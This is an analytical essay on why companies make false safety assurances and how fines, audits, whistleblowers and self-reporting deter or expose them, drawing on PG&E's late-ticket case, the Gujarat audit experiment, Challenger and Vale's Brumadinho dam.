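Before people dig in California, they notify a central service, and the owners of buried pipes and cables have two working days to mark their locations, unless the excavator agrees to more time. Each request creates a record called a ticket. A late ticket is dangerous because someone may start digging and hit an unmarked gas line.

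In 2010 PG&E's auditors found that its ticket software let an employee stop the timer on a ticket just by opening the record, without marking anything. The company's 99 percent on-time rate for that year was therefore unreliable. A second audit in 2012 found that nobody had fixed the fault. By the end of 2012 PG&E had fixed only part of the problem but believed it had fixed all of it.

Consultants later estimated that PG&E had up to 170,135 late tickets between 2012 and February 2017. The company had recorded only 34,998, so it had wrongly counted up to 135,137 as on time. The consultants thought their method was more likely to overcount than undercount. PG&E conceded that employees had falsified some tickets, but nobody established how many. Employees exploited the software fault on other tickets, and some entries may have been honest. The company's late responses contributed to 67 incidents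 in which excavators hit its gas lines.

Employees knew about the false figures long before senior managers acted on them. Administrative Law Judge Allen (2020), in *Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Allen*, describes how the problem came out:

- In April 2016 the federal pipeline regulator warned the state commission's safety division that PG&E might have falsified many of its records.
- In May PG&E's quality managers told senior leaders about unreported late tickets. Jesus Soto, the vice president in charge of gas operations, asked another vice president to investigate, but that executive never reported back.
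- In June the safety division asked PG&E for its late-ticket figures.
- In March 2017 visiting reviewers from the gas industry's trade association told Soto that staff were "shielding" the true performance and that employees knew it.

PG&E brought in outside consultants only after this. It later admitted giving the California Public Utilities Commission false information, but said "there was no intent to mislead", according to ABC10. The commission, however, said PG&E had knowingly supplied inaccurate counts.

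In October 2019 PG&E agreed with the safety division and a union coalition to pay a $5 million fine and spend $60 million of shareholders' money on improvements. PG&E was in bankruptcy because of wildfire liability, including for the 2018 Camp Fire, and the safety division said this was partly why it had accepted less.

Allen called the sum "oddly low". If PG&E could deduct the $60 million from its taxes, he noted, the settlement might really cost it about $49 million. It also earmarked $41.3 million for 63 extra marking staff, although customers were already paying for more staff than the agreement required. He then estimated a reasonable penalty from the violations themselves:

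| Violation | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate tickets | 135,137 tickets at $500 each, the legal minimum | $67.5 million |
| Managers' failure to fix the problem | 1,520 days at $5,000 to $20,000 | $7.6 million to $30.4 million |
| Too few qualified electrical workers to help mark lines | 1,825 days at $5,000 to $20,000 | $9.1 million to $36.5 million |

This gave a range of $84.2 million to $134.4 million. In January 2020 Allen approved the settlement on condition that the total rise to $110 million, of which $44 million would be a fine and $66 million would go to specified improvements. Any of the $66 million left unspent after four years would go to the state. He also required directors and senior executives to visit marking crews at least once every three years. PG&E and the other parties had 20 days to accept these terms, which also needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

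### Did the penalties change PG&E's behaviour?

It is hard to treat the three matters as a simple test of deterrence, because PG&E was still making some of its false statements while the authorities were investigating others.

| What PG&E did | When | Penalty | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the NTSB its policy was a draft | April 2011 | $500,000 of a $3 million criminal fine, January 2017 | 5 years 9 months |
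| Delayed correcting the record on Line 147 | November 2012 to July 2013 | $11.45 million, December 2013 | 5 to 13 months |
| Filed the misleading "Errata" | July 2013 | $2.9 million, December 2013 | 5 months |
| Reported too few late tickets | 2012 to February 2017 | $110 million, January 2020 | 3 to 8 years |

The San Bruno penalties cannot have influenced the 2013 filing, because both came after it. But PG&E knew that the commission was investigating the explosion and the company's record-keeping, and that the commission had threatened "very significant fines". PG&E still did not promptly make a formal correction.

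The late tickets are stronger evidence that penalties had a limited effect. PG&E kept reporting inaccurate figures after the 2013 fine, which was largely for telling the commission about an error too late, and after the $1.6 billion penalty. In August 2016 the California Public Utilities Commission (2016) fined the company another $25.6 million over its records for gas distribution pipes. A federal jury convicted PG&E the same month, and the company responded that it had made "unprecedented progress" since the explosion, according to Carrier Management (2016). By then, its senior managers had known for about three months that staff had left late tickets out of the reports.

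PG&E might have behaved worse without these penalties, and some of the money went into safer pipes. But the penalties mostly targeted the part of the business where the authorities had found a problem. For example, the compliance programme that Judge Henderson ordered covered gas transmission but not the crews who mark buried lines. The Japanese reforms after TEPCO's inspection scandal had a similar limit.

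## Why firms give assurances their evidence does not support

A firm can profit from a false safety assurance even if it expects a fine, because it gains immediately and pays the fine years later, if at all. That may explain some of what PG&E and the Japanese utilities did. Firms also issue false assurances that nobody planned. The people who write the statement may never see the evidence, or the engineers who see it may have convinced themselves that it is reassuring. A bigger fine makes lying less profitable, but it prevents unplanned false assurances only if it pushes the firm to change how it shares information internally.

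### When a false assurance pays

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. If the offence brings in an income Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, the offender's expected utility is:

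p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U measures how much a given income is worth to the offender. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, U(Y) is Y, and the expression simplifies to Y − pf. The offence pays if the extra income it brings over honest conduct is at least the expected penalty, pf.

Safety assurances need two adjustments. Penalties arrive late, and a firm cannot lose more than it owns. A false assurance therefore pays if:

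B > p × min(F + L + R, A) / (1 + r)^t

- B is the firm's gain from the false statement, such as the repairs or lost sales it avoids.
- p is the chance that someone discovers the falsehood and the firm pays for it.
- F is the fine.
- L is the liability that the false statement adds.
- R is the business the firm loses because it misled people.
- A is the firm's assets, and "min" means that the firm pays the smaller of the two amounts.
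- r is the discount rate, roughly what the firm could earn on its money each year.
- t is the number of years before it pays.

L is easy to overestimate because it covers only the extra amount a company owes because its assurance was false, such as punitive damages for deceit or damages from a suit by investors. Suppose a gas line explodes and the company owes the victims $300 million, whether it had described the line as tested or untested. The $300 million gives the company a good reason to repair the pipe but no reason to tell the truth about it, so it is not part of L. Similarly, California's electric utilities must pay for property that their equipment burns even if they were not at fault, so a misleading report about the equipment may add little to what they owe. However, if a truthful report would have made the regulator close the gas line, the falsehood made the explosion more likely,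 and L should include the additional expected damages.

R likewise includes lost business only from customers who leave because the firm deceived them, since those who leave because a product is dangerous would also have left after an honest report. Most households cannot switch to another gas network, so a gas utility's R is close to zero.

### What a $50 million fine is worth

Suppose a false assurance saves a company $100 million. The chance of discovery is 20 percent, the penalty comes after five years, the discount rate is 8 percent, and L and R are zero. A dollar due in five years costs the company about 68 cents today. The expected cost of a $50 million fine is therefore 0.2 × 0.68 × $50 million, or about $7 million, which leaves the company with an expected gain of about $93 million. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be about $735 million.

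The fine needed changes a great deal with the odds and the delay:

| Chance of discovery | Penalty after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.16 billion | $2.94 billion | $4.32 billion |
| 20% | $540 million | $735 million | $1.08 billion |
| 50% | $216 million | $294 million | $432 million |
| 100% | $108 million | $147 million | $216 million |

Raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 percent cuts the necessary fine by 60 percent. Cutting the delay from ten years to five reduces it by about a third. The $50 million fine is too small in every case in the table, even if the company is certain to pay it within a year.

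For a company that cares only about its average loss, a 10 percent chance of a $1.47 billion fine is as bad as a 20 percent chance of a $735 million fine. Becker concluded from this that the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously, because police and courts cost money while a fine only moves money from one party to another. He also reported a common view among people with experience of the courts that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, that would be true only of offenders who like taking risks.

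### Firms that cannot pay

A more practical problem with enormous fines is that few companies could pay them. With a 1 percent chance of discovery, the fine in the example would have to be about $14.7 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. His corporate example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets. The utility might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility could never lose more than its $100 million. It might also spend too little on the plant's safety.

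If the company in the earlier example had $400 million in assets, no fine could deter it. Losing everything would cost it about $54 million in present terms, just over half of what it gained. The authorities would instead have to raise the chance of discovery to about 37 percent.

An accident further limits what a company can lose for a false assurance, because compensating the victims uses up its assets. If a company with $400 million owes $300 million to the victims of an explosion, it has only $100 million left to lose for having lied about the pipe. PG&E's bankruptcy similarly helped keep down the settlement over its late tickets.

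Shavell compared strict liability, under which an injurer pays for every accident it causes, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took too little care. Negligence works better on injurers with few assets, because proper care removes their liability altogether instead of only making it less likely.

His argument also applies to statements. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets faces a $200 million penalty for a false report, so the most it can lose is $50 million. A proper check of its records costs $6 million and would cut the chance of a penalty from 20 to 10 percent. If the law punishes every false report, the check reduces the firm's expected loss by 10 percent of $50 million, or $5 million, and the firm won't do it. If the law excuses firms that checked properly, the check removes the entire 20 percent risk, which reduces the expected loss by $10 million, and is worth doing.

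Lawmakers can also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that either requirement may keep firms with few assets out of an activity. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are, and less careful if it cannot. An insurer that learns about a pipeline from the same faulty database as the regulator can't see much of how careful the firm is.

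### The manager's own calculation

The employees who write a firm's reports don't necessarily lose what the firm loses if a false report is exposed. Suppose a manager gets a $300,000 bonus if a project finishes on schedule, which will happen only if a report leaves out a failed test. If the omission is discovered while the manager still works at the firm, the manager loses $3 million in salary and unpaid share awards.

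With the same 20 percent chance and five-year delay, that prospect has an expected present cost of about $408,000 for a manager who is sure to stay. Such a manager would do better to report the failed test. For a manager with a one in ten chance of still being there in five years, the expected cost is about $41,000, and the manager can collect the bonus. Raising the company's fine from $50 million to $735 million makes no difference to this manager, who will probably have left before the company pays it. A penalty that still applies after managers leave, such as having to repay old bonuses, would affect the decision.

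Senior managers who expect to stay can have a short horizon too. In *Organized illusions*, the law professor Donald Langevoort (1997) asked why managers mislead the stock market when their company is not selling shares and the bad news usually comes out anyway. One answer, which he credited to Jennifer Arlen and William Carney, is that managers lie when the truth would bankrupt the company and cost them their jobs. They have little more to lose if someone finds out later, so even a few months' delay is worth having. Langevoort added that an optimistic statement to investors may really be meant for customers or employees, who might leave if they knew the truth.

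### When candour costs money now

For some firms, reporting a problem honestly brings an immediate and certain loss. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day and reporting a crack would close it for 200 days, costing the operator $200 million. If the operator hides the crack, it faces the same 20 percent chance of a penalty in five years as before, so the fine would have to be about $1.47 billion to make honesty pay. At these odds, each extra day of closure adds more than $7 million to the necessary fine.

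A delayed product launch may cost much less, since most of the sales come later. Postponing $100 million of profit by three months costs about $2 million at an 8 percent discount rate. The delay costs far more if a rival permanently wins those customers. Firms competing to launch first therefore have a stronger reason to call a product ready than firms with no rivals.

Regulators partly control B because they decide what happens to firms that own up. If the regulator could safely let the cracked reactor run for half of those 200 days, owning up would cost $100 million and the fine needed would halve. Fear of a shutdown may have been one reason TEPCO put off its tsunami work. But some reactors do have to close, and if owning up to a crack costs very little, operators have less reason to prevent cracks.

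### What a utility gains by skipping work

Price regulation gives utilities a particular reason to report work they haven't done. California's commission sets the large utilities' budgets every four years, and a company keeps whatever it saves on operations until the next budget.

Suppose the commission approves $100 million a year for inspecting and testing pipes. A company that spends the full amount on the work earns nothing on it, but one that does only $80 million worth keeps $20 million a year, or $80 million over the four years, provided that nobody asks about the missing inspections. It can easily avoid the question by reporting the programme as complete. A company that finds a cheaper way to do the same inspections also keeps the difference, which the rule is partly meant to encourage. The regulator cannot easily tell efficiency from skipped work by looking at the accounts alone.

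Capital spending creates the opposite incentive, because the utility earns a return on it. Admitting that an old pipe is unsafe can raise profits if the commission lets the utility charge customers for a replacement. The same incentive may explain PG&E's enthusiasm for burying power lines to prevent wildfires. A study by Southern California Edison, another of the state's large utilities, found that a dollar spent replacing bare lines with covered ones reduced the risk four times as much as a dollar spent burying lines. But burying lines is a much bigger investment, so it is more profitable for the utility.

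Utilities are therefore likely to be less reliable about routine work than about equipment that needs replacing. PG&E's late tickets fit this pattern, because customers were already paying for extra marking staff.

### False assurances without a liar

All of this assumes that somebody weighed the costs and benefits. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls such a person an "amoral calculator" and doubts that calculation explains most corporate misconduct. It clearly fits some cases, such as Ford's, where executives compared in writing the cost of redesigning the Pinto, a car involved in fatal accidents, with a money value for the deaths the old design would cause. But she also cites Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found evidence of a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only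 two. Private firms may calculate more than public bodies do, since their managers answer for profits.

Vaughan's own evidence comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The fault was in its solid rocket boosters, and engineers had warned the night before that the cold made launching risky. Vaughan first suspected "amoral, calculating managers", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After reading through NASA's documents, she concluded that the managers had followed the agency's rules and made a mistake.

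Vaughan's explanation starts almost ten years earlier. NASA's engineers had not predicted any damage to the boosters, but some shuttles came back with it. Each time, the engineers treated the damage as a new danger, found a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight, fixed it and recommended flying again. Most flights had no damage, so the problem looked random. The engineers gradually accepted more damage and kept certifying the boosters as an "Acceptable Risk". She calls this the normalization of deviance. NASA's senior officials relied on this certification as a safety assurance for every launch.

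A gas company's standards could slip in the same way. An inspection runs a week late and nothing happens, then another runs three weeks late. After a few years, "inspected on schedule" in the annual report means "inspected within a couple of months", and the people who write it no longer notice the difference.

Warnings can also get lost between departments. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and the officials who reviewed each launch depended on what each part's engineers chose to present. On the night before Challenger's launch, 34 people at sites in three states discussed the cold by telephone. The engineers at the booster contractor recommended waiting. Their managers then left the call to talk privately, overruled them and came back recommending launch. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected.

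No one on that call needed to hide anything for the objection to disappear, but people in a company may have reasons to suppress objections. Langevoort points out that middle managers may distort what they tell senior managers for selfish reasons, and that senior managers may then mislead the public in good faith.

Uncertain data leave room for wishful thinking. An engineer might calculate the strength of an old pipe by multiplying four uncertain figures. If the engineer chooses a value 10 percent too high for each, the result is 46 percent too high, although the engineer could easily defend any one of the four choices. Langevoort suggests that whole firms develop "perceptual filters" of this kind, which help the business run smoothly and keep its managers from recognising risks.

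Finally, the person who drafts the statement may never have seen the evidence. PG&E's letter about its "draft" policy may be an example, if the vice president's testimony was right. When a firm divides the work this way, it can break the law even if each employee does something legitimate.

A firm can benefit from this kind of confusion. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its pipeline records are wrong. A check costs $2 million, and if it finds errors, the company will have to spend $50 million on repairs, so checking costs $17 million on average. If the law punishes only statements that the speaker knows to be false, the company can avoid both this expense and the penalty by not checking. The law encourages checking when it excuses firms that checked carefully, rather than any firm that didn't know its statement was false.

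### Telling the explanations apart

Evidence from inside the firm can help an investigator work out how a false statement came about:

| Evidence | Points to calculation | Points to an organisational cause |
|---|---|---|
| Figures used inside the firm | Staff kept accurate figures and relied on them privately | The firm used the same wrong figures for its own decisions |
| The warning | It reached the person who wrote the statement | It stopped in another department |
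| Direction of the errors | Nearly all favour the firm | They go both ways |
| Timing | Reports get more accurate when an audit is due | Accuracy stays the same whatever the chance of being caught |
| Response to questions | Staff rewrite or destroy records | Staff hand over the records and are surprised by them |

If errors were equally likely to help or hurt the firm, 20 in a row would all help it only about once in a million times. Such a run would rule out plain carelessness, but it would not show that the firm lied, because wishful thinking produces one-sided errors as reliably as lying does. How staff respond when questioned is better evidence of intent. Chubu's staff rewrote earthquake data after the regulator's hearings had begun, and it is hard to see how they could have done that unintentionally.

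Following the rules, which Vaughan emphasises, is weaker evidence of innocence, because a manager who was calculating the odds would also follow procedure, as protection in case something went wrong. The contractor's engineers had also recommended against launching, so the managers had a plain warning that night. Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years before, when engineers and managers agreed with each other and kept flying. It also fits the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after which investigators found much the same organisational causes still in place. A fine probably would not have removed those causes, since the destruction of Challenger had not.

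An honest mistake can also lead to a deliberate lie. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting*, studied 49 firms that faced action from the US securities regulator for misstating their accounts. About a quarter of the misstatements met the legal standard for intent. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily deliberate, but it made the firm more likely to need an intentional misstatement later to cover the gap. The sample includes only firms that the regulator caught, and it concerns earnings rather than safety, but an overoptimistic safety report could lead to a deliberately false one in the same way.

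Suppose an optimistic engineer reports that a pipe is sound when it needs a $20 million repair. Three years later the firm realises the mistake. Admitting it would mean paying for the repair and perhaps a $30 million penalty for three years of wrong reports, so silence now saves the firm $50 million, up from $20 million at the start. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent and discovery would take five years, the extra fine needed to make the firm admit the mistake rises from about $147 million to about $367 million.

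## How false assurances are discovered

A false safety assurance usually comes to light through an accident, a tip, an inspection, an audit or the firm's own admission. A firm weighs the chance of being discovered in one of these ways against what it gains by misleading people. The means of discovery also affects whether the truth comes out before anyone is hurt or decades later.

### Accidents

An accident reveals a false assurance only if the hazard was real, and only after causing harm. The weld under San Bruno was faulty for 54 years before it failed. Hamaoka's reactors were idle and the expected earthquake has not come, so no accident would have revealed Chubu's manipulated data.

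The rarer a disaster is, the less a firm has to fear that it will expose a false assurance. If a pipe with a false test record has a 1 percent chance of bursting each year, the chance that it bursts within ten years is slightly under 10 percent, and by then the person who wrote the record may well have retired.

After an accident, though, a firm has difficulty withholding its records. Investigators can demand decades of documents and compare ones that nobody had compared before. The firm can still try to mislead investigators, as PG&E did when it called its pressure policy a draft.

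### Tips

Employees and contractors can spot a false statement before it causes harm, because they see both the firm's files and what it says about them. Tips exposed falsified inspection records at TEPCO and earthquake data at Chubu, but each tip reached the government more than ten years after the falsification began.

A firm can make a tip less likely by limiting how many people know that a report is false. If ten employees know, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of disclosing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent. If only two know, it is about 10 percent.

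Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined who exposed all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In the paper's 2007 draft, employees exposed the largest share of cases (19 percent), followed by industry regulators (16 percent), and the media and auditors (14 percent each). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, exposed only 6 percent. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010), employees exposed 17 percent of the 216 cases in a later version, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, came second with 14.5 percent.

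Most of these were frauds on investors, which short sellers and analysts look for. Short sellers don't profit from finding that a gas main lacks a test record, so employees may matter even more in exposing false safety claims. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, tries to estimate how many go undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that collapsed in 2002. Those companies then came under unusually close scrutiny, and more of their frauds came out. The economists concluded that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

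### Paying whistleblowers

Employees who speak up often suffer for it. In the 2010 published version of the whistleblower study, 82 percent of the employees whose names were public said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Laws against retaliation, which California has extended to some employees of AI developers, reduce that harm but give employees no positive reason to come forward.

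The US False Claims Act lets a private person bring a "qui tam" suit on the government's behalf against a company that has defrauded it, and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15 to 30 percent. These rewards are often available in American health care because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent in others.

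Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for whistleblowers increased detection without increasing frivolous suits, although companies object that rewards attract false or opportunistic claims. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, Heemin Lee of Baruch College compared companies that were covered by state whistleblower reward laws with companies that were not, and concluded that such laws can help deter fraud.

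That evidence concerns lawsuits, which take time and money to bring. Sending a tip to an agency takes almost none of either, and Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* models how good information can get lost among bad. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips, of which 50 are sound, and has time to investigate 100. If it cannot tell which tips are sound, it will find about five of them. If every tipster had to hire a lawyer and file a suit, perhaps 95 weak claims and 40 sound ones would remain, and the same 100 investigations would find about 30 sound claims. However, ten people with sound information would stay silent.

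The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, argued in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) that letting employees bypass a company's own reporting system and go straight to court undermines compliance programmes. It proposed limiting these employees' awards to 10 percent and capping all awards at $15 million.

A company that wants to know about its problems would fix them sooner if employees told it first. At Chubu, however, staff twice raised concerns internally and senior managers dismissed them. The SEC's reward programme offers a sensible compromise by giving an employee who reports internally 120 days to go to the SEC and still count as having reported on the date of the internal report.

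The False Claims Act would not help with most of the false assurances in utility cases, because it covers false claims for government money. A gas company that misreports its pipeline tests to a safety regulator is usually not requesting government money.

### Inspections

An inspector can visit a site, open files and question staff before anything has gone wrong, but sees only a sample. Suppose a gas company claims to have complete records for 10,000 sections of pipe, but the records for 2 percent of them are missing. An inspector who checks 50 sections at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one missing record. If only 0.1 percent are missing, the chance falls to 5 percent. Inspections are therefore much more likely to catch widespread falsehoods than isolated ones, even when an isolated one concerns the most dangerous pipe in the network.

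These odds apply only if the inspector chooses the files. If the company chooses them, the chance of finding a gap may be close to zero. A company that knows when the inspector is coming can also follow the rules only for that day. Volkswagen automated this with software that detected the official emissions test and cut its diesel cars' pollution only during the test.

Inspectors are much better at finding false assurances when someone has told them where to look. The NRA reviewed Chubu's calculations for years without noticing the manipulation, and asked for the contractor's original reports only after receiving a tip.

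### Auditors in Gujarat

Regulators with too few inspectors often make companies hire an outside auditor instead. The auditor can see more than an inspector who visits occasionally, but depends on the company for the next contract.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much it matters that factories choose and pay their own auditors, as they did in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, for which the auditor was supposed to visit three times and measure the pollution in the factory's air and waste water. An audit firm could not check the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would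 cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile mill, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
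- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew the odds of these "backchecks" but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

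Near the end, the researchers also ran backchecks on factories under the old system, without warning the factories' auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the legal limit for particulates (the dust and soot from boiler chimneys), but the backchecks found 59 percent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a factory to look compliant but not so low as to raise suspicion.

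| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that backchecks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False "compliant" readings fell by about 80 percent under the new audit system, although some auditors were clearly still understating the particulate figures. The improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system.

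About six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports the reduction as 28 percent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and it was mainly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

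The pattern of penalties probably explains this. When the regulator's own inspectors found a factory polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power less than 10 percent of the time. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but moderate polluters had little to fear, so better information changed behaviour only where the regulator was ready to act on it.

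The researchers made all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The trial lasted only two years, and in a permanent scheme auditors might learn to bribe the people doing the backchecks. Factories still knew the audit dates in advance. The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

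In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then adopted random assignment in national rules, which also bar auditors from checking projects whose environmental impact assessments they prepared. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines, although pay was one of the two reasons the old audits were unreliable.

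### The dam at Brumadinho

Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, owned a tailings dam above Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil. The dam held back the wet waste from processing ore. Brazilian rules required an outside engineer to declare such dams stable, and Vale chose and paid the engineer.

The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, signed declarations in June and September 2018 that the dam was stable. Its analysis had given a safety factor of 1.09, meaning roughly that the dam was 9 percent stronger than it needed to be to stay up. Specialists had advised Vale to require at least 1.3. Brazilian investigators obtained a May 2018 email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote that the dam seemed likely to fail the assessment, that refusing to sign would stop work at the mine, and that Vale would press the firm to sign. TÜV SÜD also did consulting work for Vale. It has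 denied responsibility for the disaster and says its declarations complied with the rules.

The dam burst on 25 January 2019. The mud crushed a dining hall for Vale's workers and killed 270 people. A refusal to sign would have halted work in the mud's path, which might have saved many of them even if nobody could have prevented the collapse.

Vale's shares also trade in New York, and in April 2022 the SEC sued the company for misleading investors (SEC, 2022). The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. Vale denied this and said it would defend itself vigorously (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022). Eleven months later it agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the case, including a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest (SEC,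 *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023). A court entered the final judgment on 11 April 2023, according to NYU Law.

The settlement came more than four years after the collapse and equaled about 1.4 percent of the $4 billion in market value that Vale lost. In 2021 the company also agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion, for the damage the mud did in Brazil. That much larger payment gave Vale a much stronger reason to prevent a collapse than to describe the dam honestly.

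Random assignment would have stopped Vale from choosing who certified its dam. Gujarat's backchecks would be harder to copy, because two competent engineers can disagree about the strength of wet mine waste, while two laboratories testing the same water should get similar results. In this case, however, a second engineer could have found the problem just by reading the first one's report.

### Owning up

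A firm can report its own violation before any harm occurs, and nobody else has better access to the evidence. But it can report only what it knows, and it may choose to stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), worked out what penalty would persuade a firm to report.

Suppose the authorities have a probability p of discovering a violation and fine the firm F if they do. A firm that stays silent then pays pF on average, so it will report the violation if the penalty for a reported violation is slightly lower. With a 20 percent chance of discovery and a $50 million fine, the penalty for a reported violation should be just under $10 million.

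This discount makes almost no difference to a firm deciding whether to break the rules, because the firm expects to lose about $10 million whether it plans to confess or keep quiet. The authorities no longer have to investigate firms that have confessed. If they normally inspect a fifth of 1,000 firms and 100 confess, they can inspect 180 of the remaining 900 instead of 200 of the original 1,000, and the odds of inspection stay the same for everyone else. A regulator that hears about a dangerous pipe early can also get it fixed.

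In practice the discount often has to be larger, because the fine for a concealed violation comes years later. With the same five-year delay and discount rate as before, the penalty for admitting the violation has to be below about $6.8 million.

Repairs are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that a firm must spend $20 million on a repair if it admits the violation or is caught. Leaving the delay aside, the expected cost of silence is 20 percent of $70 million, or $14 million, while confessing costs at least $20 million. The firm will therefore stay silent even if the regulator offers a complete amnesty. An amnesty would work only if the chance of discovery exceeded about 29 percent.

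Private lawsuits can also weaken a company's reason to disclose. The Institute for Legal Reform complains that whistleblowers can pursue a qui tam suit even after the company has disclosed the facts to the government. But the prospect that an employee will report first raises p and gives the company a reason to disclose quickly.

When p, the chance of discovery, is close to zero, self-reporting hardly works. If a violation carries a $50 million fine when discovered, the penalty for reporting it must be under $500,000 at a 1 percent chance of discovery and under $50,000 at 0.1 percent. Firms will not report if the regulator charges more. A $50,000 penalty may bring in reports, but a firm that saved $100 million by skipping its pipeline tests would gladly pay it. For a $10 million self-reporting penalty to be attractive at a 0.1 percent chance of discovery, the fine for concealment would have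 to exceed $10 billion, more than most firms could pay.

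## What fines and liability for damage deter

Studies comparing many firms have found that environmental enforcement reduces pollution, but there is much less evidence on whether fines make firms more honest. Southern Water, which treats sewage in south-east England, is a useful case because it paid separately for polluting and for reporting false data. PG&E paid a small criminal fine after its power line started California's deadliest wildfire, but it went bankrupt because of its liability for the damage.

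### Evidence from many firms

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) tried to average all the measured effects of the law on corporate offending. They found 265 usable studies, from experiments to simple correlations, and calculated 25 averages for different sanctions and subjects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25.

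None of the four concerned punitive sanctions, such as fines, used alone. Ten company-level studies of such sanctions found an average correlation of 0.083 between punishment and compliance (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Six studies of combined sanctions found an average of 0.114 (0.01 to 0.22). Only the second result is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, and neither explains much more than 1 percent of the variation in offending. The data are too limited to show that fines fail or that combined sanctions work much better.

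Results for regulatory policy, including inspections, conflicted. Eight company-level comparisons showed a large deterrent effect, while 18 correlational studies showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. Regulators tend to inspect and punish the worst firms most, so punishment and offending can rise together even where punishment works. Weaker study designs also tended to show more deterrence. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016) used 80 results from 58 studies and again found a consistent effect only for combined sanctions. Schell-Busey had also worked on the earlier review, so the two findings are not independent.

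The evidence on pollution alone is more encouraging. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concluded that enforcement significantly reduces both violations and emissions. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one extra fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds the following year. Unfined mills improved almost as much as the fined mill.

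More recently, Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) harsher treatment of repeat air polluters. In their model, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher if the EPA imposed the same total fines without this escalation.

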